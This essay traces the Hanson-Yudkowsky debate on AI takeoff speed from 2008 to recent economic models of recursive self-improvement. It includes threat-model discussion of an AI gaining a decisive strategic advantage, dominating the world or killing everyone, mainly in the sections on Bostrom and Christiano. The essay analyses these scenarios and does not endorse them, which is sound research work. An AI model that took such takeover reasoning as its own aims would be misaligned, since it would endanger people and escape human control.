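FHI outlasted the group blog by 15 years, until Oxford closed it on April 16, 2024. In a farewell statement, the institute said it had faced "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, its home in the university. By its account, in 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Bostrom, who left Oxford afterward, told the *Guardian* that the closure was death by bureaucracy.

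Oxford gave the press a much vaguer explanation. A spokesperson said the university regularly considers how best to organize its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The spokesperson praised FHI's contribution to an emerging field and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

Sandberg was more critical of his own side in the institute's final report. He wrote that FHI hadn't put enough effort into university politics or good relations with its faculty, and had sometimes misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages. His explanation is more believable than one that blames only the administrators, and it fits the dates the institute gave. Some coverage of the closure mentioned a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s and apologized for in January 2023. The email may have made the institute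 harder to defend, but the hiring freeze was already more than two years old when he apologized.

The faculty hasn't given a comparably detailed account of the freeze, so the public record comes mostly from the people who lost their institute.

### Separate front pages

The discussion of AI probably lost fewer economists in the split than one might think. Hanson, Balan and Miller were the only economists among the frequent authors listed in *Misc Meta*, a December 2007 notice on the blog. Hanson made most of the economic case in the takeoff debate, with some help from Miller.

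Before the split, Hanson was unusually hard to avoid. When Yudkowsky posted his history of optimization in June 2008, Hanson replied the same day to the same readers. Hanson and another reader also got Yudkowsky to withdraw a mistaken remark about growth economics. After the split, someone who came to LessWrong to learn about AI could read for weeks without coming across an economist who thought the whole picture was wrong.

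LessWrong's rules made it less likely that a critic would turn up. To post on Overcoming Bias, an outsider had needed to impress Hanson with an essay. To post on LessWrong, an outsider needed 20 points of *karma*, earned when other users voted for their comments, unless an administrator let them in. This was far more open, and within days Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk had posted there about whether bad ideas spread like diseases. But a critic now had to start by pleasing a crowd that had gathered around Yudkowsky's essays. Few economics professors would go to that trouble, and those who already had blogs had no need to.

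Hanson also lost by the split, because the people best able to criticize his forecasts now wrote mostly elsewhere. He and Yudkowsky still read each other, and in 2010 they argued about reference classes across the two sites. That February, Hanson compared minds to cities on his own blog. But each now wrote mainly for readers who had chosen his site, and those readers had to follow a link to find out what the other man thought.

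## From blog posts to reports and books, 2011–2018

On June 29, 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again, this time in person, at a private event held by Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. The question was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. It left out most of what they had covered in 2008 and focused on local takeoff, the part they disagreed about most.

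### Ten insights or a city

Yudkowsky asked the audience to picture "a brain in a box in a basement," a phrase he said he had stolen. In this scenario, a small team adds some deep insights of its own to the published ones and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. In 2008 he had spoken of a few such insights, but according to the transcript in the e-book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he now guessed that about ten were missing: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand. Probably not a hundred either." He based this guess on looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and judging how much was left to explain, and he admitted that it rested more on intuition than on experiment. He also argued that the design of the brain can't be very long, because the human genome fits into 750 megabytes, most of which he considered junk.

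Hanson again compared minds with cities. He argued that someone could lay out a better New York in the desert, with the roads and subways in the right places, but hardly anyone would move there. Yudkowsky said intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a function. The size of the genome limits how much design a newborn's brain can contain, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because newborns can't do research and an adult scientist has learned most of what she knows from other people.

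Hanson and Yudkowsky spent a lot of time on chimpanzees. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people and plenty of skills of their own, yet don't do better than us in any branch of science. Hanson replied that chimpanzees might be useful in many jobs if they were willing to take orders, which few animals are. When Yudkowsky asked whether tame chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said that many roles in a laboratory don't require much intelligence.

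Hanson made a more important concession, that brain emulations could bring sudden change. An emulation that is almost right is useless, but one that works is as capable as a person and easy to copy. If computers were already cheap when the last technical problem was solved, the first team to succeed could suddenly run a huge number of emulated workers. He thought this was most dangerous if the last problem was modeling brain cells, because nobody could tell when a team would succeed. If it was scanning a brain, a big consortium would probably fund the work. He still considered sudden change fairly unlikely, since he expected computing to be expensive when the other parts were ready.

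An audience member then asked whether a takeoff was more likely to be local if an AI took less time to go from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. Yudkowsky said yes, and Hanson agreed, provided all the other speeds stayed the same. Those speeds matter because much more changes in a year if the whole economy doubles every month than if it doubles every fifteen years.

Before the debate, 45 people voted for Yudkowsky's side and 40 for Hanson's. Afterward, 32 voted for Yudkowsky's and 33 for Hanson's. Hanson had technically won, but the main effect was that about 20 people no longer took a side, and he told the audience that they should be undecided. On his blog, he added that the result probably revealed little about him, because contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

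Hanson's post, "Debating Yudkowsky," is clearer than anything he said in the live debate. He wrote that the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. He excluded the speed of silicon and the ability to edit code, because every competing AI team would have those. The remaining question was whether one team could find an architecture so good that its AI would start out knowing almost nothing and, within a few weeks, know more than the rest of the world.

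He also had a better answer about chimpanzees. A species benefits little from culture until it has enough of it, and early humans had more to gain because they had language, free hands and wide ranges. Once they passed the threshold, chimpanzees couldn't copy them. This would explain why one species took over without a big improvement in brain design. It is also compatible with a milder form of Yudkowsky's theory, in which a small change carries a mind past some other threshold.

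In February 2013 Hanson answered the complaint that he treated farming and industry as the one true analogy. He said he was using history only for a "useful, if weak" starting estimate. He argued that dozens of factors had affected growth over the last few million years, but there had been very few sudden and lasting accelerations, so he wanted a reason to think that an AI's ability to redesign itself was special.

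### A free e-book and a skeptical friend

By then the debate had become a standard reference for people who hadn't read the blog. One reader typed out much of Yudkowsky's side of the Jane Street event in *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, calling it a good, concise statement of his position. According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Luke Muehlhauser asked Kaj Sotala in the spring of 2012 to summarize and analyze the dispute. Muehlhauser ran Yudkowsky's institute at the time, and in 2013 it published the posts, the transcript and Sotala's summary as a free e-book.

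Sotala grouped the arguments by subject and occasionally added his own analysis. He questioned Yudkowsky's claim that star formation is a blind search while evolution is a cumulative one, arguing that stars also form from what earlier processes left behind. He also applied Amdahl's law to self-sufficiency. The Swedish statistician Häggström considered the summary competent and fair but thought it added little to the original posts.

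In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, Häggström also wasn't sure Yudkowsky had conclusively explained why a self-improving AI would escape the limit that had stopped Engelbart's tools. Even if the AI did most of the research itself, outside logistics could become the bottleneck, unless it could improve those too.

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, was far more dismissive. Writing at Econlib (2013), he agreed that if superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. He observed that intelligent adults don't become more intelligent, even when they study intelligence for a living, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off.

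Caplan's readers gave two different replies. Some said that people do make themselves smarter, using pencils, computers and better study habits. Others said that people can't because they have no way to change how their brains work, but that an AI with access to its own code could. The second reply is stronger because it explains why Caplan's observation about people might not apply to machines. One commenter also pointed out that self-improvement could level off well above the human level. Caplan's post also helps show where Hanson stood among economists, since Caplan, his colleague, thought he had conceded too much.

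### What an AI gets for its trouble

Yudkowsky's main attempt to turn his posts into a research subject was *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a long technical report. In it he asked about the returns on *cognitive reinvestment*, meaning how much more thinking an AI can do each time it uses its thinking to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

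He used the atomic pile again to lay out three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle," each improvement leads to less than one further improvement. In his example, an AI's returns grow only with the logarithm of the work it puts in. If it puts in 1,000 units of work, it gains ln(1,000), or about 6.91. If it adds that gain to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gains ln(1,006.91), which is still about 6.91, so becoming smarter has barely increased its next gain.

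In an "intelligence combustion," the returns are slightly better than break-even, as they have been for the world economy. AIs gradually do more of the work and growth speeds up everywhere, but no single AI contributes much of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. The last possibility is the intelligence explosion, in which the returns are high and quick. The AI rewrites its software or gets more computing power from existing servers, so it doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory. By the time it runs out of these easy improvements, it is smart enough to build its own factories.

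Yudkowsky then collected mixed evidence on how performance responds to effort. A chess program needs exponentially more computing power to get steady gains in its rating, which suggests that self-improvement would fizzle out. But better software can make up for weaker hardware. Yudkowsky listed Deep Blue at a rating of about 2,700 and the later program Rybka 3, on an ordinary processor, at 3,202. A player with that advantage should score about 95 percent. His hardware comparison is poor, because his figure for the newer processor is apparently its clock speed, and his figure for Deep Blue leaves out its custom chess chips. Those chips did most of Deep Blue's searching, so leaving them out understates its hardware, and his conclusion about software probably still holds.

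Other cases were just as mixed. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but its chips improved even faster. The number of scientific papers doubled about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that there is no single law of returns, and that people should look for a model of the underlying causes that fits all these cases instead of picking the case that best resembles their own view of AI.

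His argument against Hanson's method came from economics itself. In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas criticized forecasts that relied on the Phillips curve, an observed tradeoff between inflation and unemployment. When the Federal Reserve tried to use the tradeoff to push unemployment down, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that a pattern may not last if a policy changes the behavior that produced it.

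Yudkowsky thought this applied to growth curves. He recalled asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at the same pace even after a cheap computer could outthink a billion people, since he thought such computers would surely design chips faster. Kurzweil replied that they would be what kept Moore's law going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, as he had already argued in 2008.

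This was a clever argument because it used a principle that most economists accept. But while a forecaster can use the critique to judge when to distrust a curve, it doesn't provide a better one. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave a lot of room for error.

Yudkowsky also explained why he thought Hanson was wrong to focus on emulations. An AI project could use its computing power to run more minds, faster minds, bigger minds or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky expected extra numbers to help least and better design to help most. Ten chimpanzees can't replace a human researcher, even though a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. After reading a draft, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible, because every model has to leave out something important. Yudkowsky accepted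 this but thought the omissions all made Hanson's forecasts too low.

Yudkowsky was less definite about speed than he had been on the blog. He wrote that an AI that was improving itself without leveling off might need "months or years," or only days or seconds, to become superintelligent. He asked researchers to write down explicit return curves and say which ones history had already ruled out. He wanted them to concentrate on questions that were important and answerable, and he doubted that the date of an intelligence explosion was one. His report made the dispute easier to study but contained no fitted model that could resolve it.

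### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In his report, Yudkowsky recommended other reading for people waiting for Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, became a bestseller, and brought the subject to a much wider audience than any blog had.

Bostrom used work by both men. His first chapter gives Hanson's growth modes and the projection of an economy that doubles about every two weeks. His chapter on takeoff quotes Yudkowsky's point that people see the village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the intelligence scale, though they are close together among possible minds. An AI could therefore seem to leap from one to the other. Bostrom took this material from a paper by Hanson and a book chapter by Yudkowsky rather than from the blog.

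He called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. By this standard the two-year takeoff that Yudkowsky had allowed for in 2008 was moderate. To analyze the speed, Bostrom proposed an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, and optimization power is the amount of well-directed effort that goes into improving it. That effort comes partly from programmers and the rest of the world, and partly from the system itself. Bostrom called the point at which the system starts to contribute most of the effort the *crossover*.

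Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system starts with an intelligence of 1 and contributes as much optimization power as it has intelligence. People outside it contribute a constant 9. If *I* is intelligence, *R* is recalcitrance and *t* is time in years, then

d*I*/d*t* = (9 + *I*) / *R*.

The crossover comes when *I* reaches 9. How recalcitrance changes determines how long the system takes to get there and how long it then needs to become ten times as intelligent.

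| Recalcitrance | Time to the crossover | Further time to reach 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as the system improves (10/*I*) | 1.8 years | 8 months |
| Stays the same (10) | 5.9 years | 17 years |
| Rises as the system improves (10 × *I*) | 27 years | about 657 years |

The same system with the same helpers can take months or centuries, depending on how quickly improvements get harder. Bostrom's equation is therefore a good way to organize the question, but like the one Yudkowsky wrote in 1998, it leaves that rate unknown.

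Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. Programmers might be missing one crucial insight, in which case the system would improve suddenly when they found it. There might be a lot of spare hardware to run it on, and it could quickly read what people had already put on the Internet. He also expected optimization power to grow as the system improved and its success attracted investment.

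Evidence from other technologies doesn't settle whether improvements get easier or harder with effort. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that costs in many industries fall as companies produce more, which could mean that improvements get easier. But part of that decline comes from progress elsewhere in the economy, and in many other cases, people who keep optimizing a system gain less from each additional effort.

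### Enough of a lead to take over

In his next chapter, Bostrom asked whether a leading project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. He thought two projects were unlikely to go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasted only days, but many could if it lasted decades. With a moderate takeoff, either could happen.

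This set a different standard from the one in Hanson's closing posts of 2008. Hanson had asked how a tiny AI could grow through some 60 doublings until it outweighed the world. Bostrom's leading project doesn't have to start tiny, and it needs only enough advantage that nobody can stop it. A large company or a government could begin much closer to that point than a team in a basement.

But whoever gains an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't take over the world. Bostrom discussed this example and suggested that an AI might be less hesitant, since it could avoid many of the risks and internal disagreements that restrain a human government. That would depend on the AI's goals and on how well it could predict the outcome, and the comparison with 1945 is little help in judging either.

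Hanson replied in a July 2014 post on his blog, "I Still Don't Get Foom." He praised Bostrom's analysis of what might follow an intelligence explosion but complained that Bostrom hardly argued that one was likely. This criticism is fair as far as the equation goes. But Bostrom didn't need a high probability to justify writing about the danger, and Hanson had said at Jane Street that somebody ought to be working on the small chance that Yudkowsky was right.

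### A world of copied people

In 2016 Hanson published *The Age of Em*. Häggström had read a privately circulated draft by 2013. The book expanded Hanson's 1994 article on uploads into a description of a whole society, including its cities, wages, friendships and politics. He assumed that brain emulations would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, perhaps within a century, and asked what standard economics and other social science implied about life afterward.

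Hanson expected most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand very productive people. Wages would fall much as he had predicted in 1994, but humans who owned property could live well on the growth of the em economy, which might double every month or so. He thought this period might last only a year or two. Doubling monthly for two years would make the economy about 17 million times as large. A typical em, running a thousand times as fast as a human brain, would experience two thousand years in that time.

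Yudkowsky had criticized Hanson's old growth model for leaving out speed, which Hanson now included. But Hanson still left out the change Yudkowsky considered most important, because his ems remain close to the human minds they came from, with only modest adjustments.

Hanson also gave much more space to the society that follows the transition than to the race that produces it. That suited his purpose, because economists have more to offer on labor markets than on who wins a race to emulate a brain. But readers who fear that the first company with an em, or emulated brain, will seize everything have to accept that it doesn't before the rest of the book can reassure them. *The Age of Em* describes a global takeoff in detail but gives only limited support to the claim that the takeoff would be global.

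### Three days of Go

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced a program that seemed to bear directly on the argument about architecture and content. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from records of human games of Go and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The new program, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules. It played against itself and repeatedly used the results to improve the neural network that chose its moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee.

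Yudkowsky responded within days in "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate." He thought the result favored his side. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over centuries, and Hanson thought an AI would need that kind of content. DeepMind had discarded all of it and built a stronger player with a simpler design.

Hanson disagreed in a post called "What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?" He was arguing about how many tools a mind needs to handle a very wide range of tasks, and a program that plays one game provides little evidence about that. He didn't deny that a simple system can do very well at a particular task, but AI researchers had produced impressive programs for narrow tasks before, and general intelligence hadn't followed.

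Both replies have some force. AlphaGo Zero was clear evidence that an AI can do without human content when it can make its own. But it played nearly five million games in those three days, and the rules determined exactly who had won each one. An AI learning to run a hospital couldn't get that much practice by running a real one. In December DeepMind reported that a more general version had also mastered chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. This weakened the objection that the success was limited to a single game, but all three games have fixed rules and a definite result.

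The program gave less support to Yudkowsky's views on secrecy and local advantage. DeepMind published its method, and by May 2018 Facebook had released a strong Go program that used a similar approach. A lead of several months mattered little in Go, but it could matter a great deal if the program were also improving AI research.

### Four years before one

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, changed what people meant by a slow takeoff in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds." He defined it by world economic growth. In a slow takeoff, there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one, and so on.

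The word "complete" is necessary because if output doubles in a year, it has also doubled over the four years that end with that year. Christiano meant that the slower doubling should be over before the one-year doubling begins. Suppose output grows by 10, 15, 25 and 35 percent in four successive years and then by 100 percent in the fifth. The first four years multiply it by about 2.1, so this is a slow takeoff. If it grows by 3, 3, 5 and 10 percent before the same final year, the first four years multiply it by only about 1.2, and the takeoff is fast.

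Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will use that one. He also argued that a large gain in technological ability could have appeared suddenly between chimpanzees and humans because evolution had selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for inventing technology. AI companies are deliberately trying to make their systems useful, so he thought they were unlikely to overlook such a gain for long.

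A slow takeoff in this sense would still be very quick by ordinary standards. World output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19 percent a year, several times faster than it does now. Christiano pointed out that AI would transform people's lives earlier in such a world than in one headed for a fast takeoff, because weaker systems would already be having large effects.

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether one project would get most of the gains. Christiano's definition doesn't measure that, so it doesn't match either side of their debate. A takeoff could be slow by his definition even if a single company captured most of the growth over ten years, and fast even if a thousand companies shared it.

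Hanson's own forecast could fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. In 2008 he expected the next transition to take a few years at most and to leave the economy doubling every week to a month. Suppose a new sector starts at 1 percent of the economy and doubles every month, while the rest of the economy keeps doubling every fifteen years. Total output would double within about seven months, after rising only about 20 percent in the four years before the sudden growth began. Under Christiano's test this would be a fast takeoff, even if firms all over the world traded freely and nobody came close to taking over.

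Yudkowsky's basement AI would usually count as fast too, since it could remain economically insignificant until shortly before it took control. But the definition works only if the growth happens and someone is there to measure it. If the AI killed everyone before it built many factories, world output might never double in a year.

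## The takeoff dispute since 2021 and the evidence to date

In September 2021 Yudkowsky began arguing about takeoff again, this time with Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo, both AI safety researchers. They held much of the discussion in a chat room, and Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, published the transcripts. Hanson took no part, but the others kept returning to his 2008 debate.

Scott Alexander had followed that debate as a blog reader, and his *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treated it as the prelude to the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. He summarized Hanson as expecting AI to arrive gradually, which fits Hanson's view of how the gains would spread better than it fits the growth rates he predicted.

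### The pile an hour earlier

Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. In a transcript on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay almost line by line. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He also thought world output was a poor measure of AI, because laws and bureaucracy hold it back more than technology does. For example, people could already design a vaccine in a day but then had to wait for approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save very little time.

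Christiano had argued that a slightly worse AI would come before a very powerful one and would have almost as large an effect. Yudkowsky agreed that the weaker AI would come first but not that its effect would be almost as large. He pointed out that there was an almost critical pile of uranium in Chicago an hour before Fermi's reactor went critical. He also asked where to find the company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's value.

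These examples show that a nearly finished technology can be nearly useless. But the reactor example also supports Christiano's view. The first atomic bomb came more than two and a half years after the Chicago pile and took an enormous industrial project, so there was still plenty of time between the sharp threshold in the physics and its effects on the world.

They had a similar disagreement about self-improvement. Christiano expected some AIs to be mediocre at it before any were great at it. Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to a nuclear reactor, where neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are hugely different. He guessed that the mediocre AI might come a month before the great one, or possibly an hour. But that interval depends on how fast the factor is rising, and the reactor comparison provides no estimate of that for AI.

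Yudkowsky also thought Christiano's point wouldn't help much even if true, because a company might earn a fortune from an excellent translation program for six months before somebody built an AI that killed everyone.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to use new results to decide between their views. When the program EfficientZero reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view. But he admitted having trouble working out how many frames MuZero, an earlier program, would have needed. Without that number, nobody could tell whether EfficientZero was a jump or part of a trend.

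Christiano and Yudkowsky got a clearer test from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Because Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, the result is about one bit of evidence for him over Christiano. But the two companies announced their scores within days of each other, which doesn't suggest that one project was pulling away from the others.

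### A correct argument about the wrong subject

In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky's early writing relied too much on "a very powerful abstraction," meaning optimization applied to itself, and neglected how messy such ideas become in the real world. Ngo found Christiano's case for substantial progress before a self-improving takeoff fairly strong.

Yudkowsky didn't remember Christiano changing his mind at all. He had changed it a lot because of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, and the success of deep learning. In 2008 he had looked for the strongest argument against Hanson and chosen self-improvement. He had missed a more boring possibility, which was that people could run fairly simple methods on far more hardware and get powerful AI that way. "Throwing 10,000 TPUs at something and actually getting progress" was not a familiar idea at the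 time, he said. (TPUs are Google's AI chips.)

He also blamed the audience, saying that he had concentrated on persuading readers because so many of them agreed with Hanson, when he should have asked how reality might differ from both men's views.

Yudkowsky thought he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that the argument had also relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would come along to make it less relevant, and that with this premise included it was incorrect. Yudkowsky replied, "Sure," and said that people should learn to state such premises.

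He still denied that he had expected self-improvement to take AI to the human level, and said he had always meant it as the way an AI would get far beyond that. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives some support for this, quoting a passage in which he calls recursive self-improvement the biggest factor in a hard takeoff but "nowhere near being the only such factor." But in December 2008 he had also said that fairly smooth progress to average human ability would be some evidence against his view. By that test, the progress of language models counts somewhat against him.

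Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought reality had turned out more extreme than his own position on the "Eliezer-Hanson axis," because simple methods had improved so fast. He conceded that AI might therefore spend a while at an interesting level below superintelligence before any foom began. Both readings have some merit, because deep learning counts against both the mechanism Yudkowsky emphasized and the slow accumulation of tools that Hanson expected.

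### Hanson after ChatGPT

Public interest in AI risk rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and interviewers wanted a skeptic. A list on Hanson's university website, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, has ten entries on the subject for May 2023. They include a debate with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn about whether to pause AI, and a conversation with Katja Grace, who had once written for Overcoming Bias. James Miller, Hanson's ally in 2008, interviewed him at the end of April.

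Hanson's argument had changed little. He said a foom would require an AI to find a way to improve itself much faster than any earlier method allowed, and the method would have to work on many kinds of task and keep working through enormous gains. The AI would also have to turn from a tool into an agent with its own goals, and those goals would have to change for the worse without its owners stopping it. He thought this combination unlikely. His argument is weaker in one respect than it was in 2008, because companies now build agents on purpose and sell them to programmers, so the change from tool to agent no longer has to happen by accident.

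In 2024 Hanson debated Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur and podcaster who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Shapira wanted to extend the 2008 debate. He prepared by practicing Hanson's side but still couldn't fully predict Hanson's answers, because Hanson kept supporting one claim with several others. This makes Hanson's position hard to attack in an interview. The position is also hard to test, because he could be wrong about language models and still be right about how innovations spread.

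Yudkowsky had moved on to trying to stop the technology. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

### How researchers now model the loop

While Hanson and Yudkowsky repeated or revised their positions, others built the kind of model that neither had built in 2008. Davidson (2023) wrote *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He used a measure called *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the algorithms.

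Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If rising investment and help from AI increase that growth to twentyfold a year, it lasts about three years and one month. Davidson expected about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. A three-year takeoff would be slower than the weeks or hours in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, but not much slower than the two years he had been willing to allow.

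Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that AI might be able to speed up its own improvement without new chips. They considered two obstacles: training a new system takes months, and testing ideas can require a great deal of computing. Better algorithms reduce both, because training and experiments then need less computing. If a three-month training run became ten times as efficient, it would take nine days. Developers may prefer to use the gain to train a larger model, though, and would then still have to wait.

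Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much progress would follow. They imagined a company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, *L* the amount of AI research labor, *C* the computing available for experiments and *R* the total research effort. Leaving out the constants, they assumed that

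d*S*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *S*^(1−*β*), where *R* = *L*^*α* × *C*^(1−*α*).

Here *λ* allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, *α* is the importance of labor compared with computing, and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *C* stays fixed and AI labor grows in proportion to *S*, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to

*S*^(*λα* − *β*).

It rises as the software improves only if *λα* is greater than *β*. Davidson and Houlden write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λα*/*β*.

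This is Yudkowsky's 1998 equation, y′ = P(y), with a definite formula for P. Its *β* term represents Hanson's objection that people find the easy improvements first. Neither man had an estimate of the numbers in 1998. Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60 percent chance that progress would at first accelerate.

To see the effect of *r*, suppose *λα* is 0.3 and the first doubling of software quality takes a month. Ten doublings multiply quality by about a thousand.

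| *r* | Time for ten doublings | Doubling time after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.8 months | 1.7 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1.2 | 8.6 months | 0.7 months |
| 2 | 6.5 months | 0.35 months |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. Even in the slowing case, the AI becomes about a thousand times better in 13 months. The model doesn't support Yudkowsky's view that a soft takeoff had to fit through a narrow "keyhole", but it does support his point about time scales, because the speed of the first doubling matters more than the exact value of *r*.

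Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of recent progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They also set a ceiling on software quality, so growth slows as quality approaches it, and warned readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers.

The results also depend on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If *α* is one-half, a hundred times as much AI labor produces ten times as much research with the same chips. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, more labor adds nothing once all the chips are in use. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labor can replace computing, but their results were inconclusive.

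### Fifteen percent per point

Economists have since used the available data to ask how strong the loop is now. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when acceleration would be *self-sustaining*, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing power. They avoided using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to full automation.

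They used *elasticities*, which measure the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another. Suppose algorithms improve by 1 percent. This affects the discovery of further improvements directly, because old ideas can make new ones easier or harder to find. It also affects discovery indirectly, by making AI more capable and therefore more useful to researchers. The condition for runaway growth is

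direct effect + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

If the total is exactly 1, algorithms improve at a constant percentage rate. Below 1, the rate falls. So Good's 1965 conclusion doesn't follow automatically, since machines could take over all AI research and each improvement could still be harder than the last. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, but even such an AI might not meet the condition.

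For their estimate, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three quantities that multiply together:

return on research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

They put the return on research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and estimated the last quantity at 6.5. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

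The best figure they had came from Anthropic, whose staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when such gains were close to zero. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

4^(1/16) = 1.09,

or 9 percent a point. The loop would then be a bit more than half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, but also that the effect per point was growing.

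The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency now grows tenfold a year. If that is right and nothing else in the calculation changes, the return on research is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to 7 percent. The loop would then already be strong enough if Anthropic's staff are right. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, two of the paper's economists said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

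A real acceleration might also be brief, because of the limit that applied to Engelbart's tools. If training depends on two algorithms that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, it can't reduce the total computing by more than half. AI agents seem best at work they can test with few resources. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, gives the example of finding better prompts. The first and largest stage of training is harder for agents to improve because it takes so long to learn whether a change worked.

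Cunningham and colleagues considered the possibility that AI would quickly get better at programming, mathematics and improving algorithms while its other abilities lagged. Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly written as if one number could describe an AI's ability. An AI that is excellent at improving benchmark scores but poor at judging people might accelerate its own research and still be unable to run a company or govern the world.

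### How fast it has gone

Nobody can test the main claim of the 2008 debate until superintelligence exists, so people have looked for smaller predictions to check. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* uses remarks that both men made in passing. Their larger claims, including those about speed, can also be partly tested.

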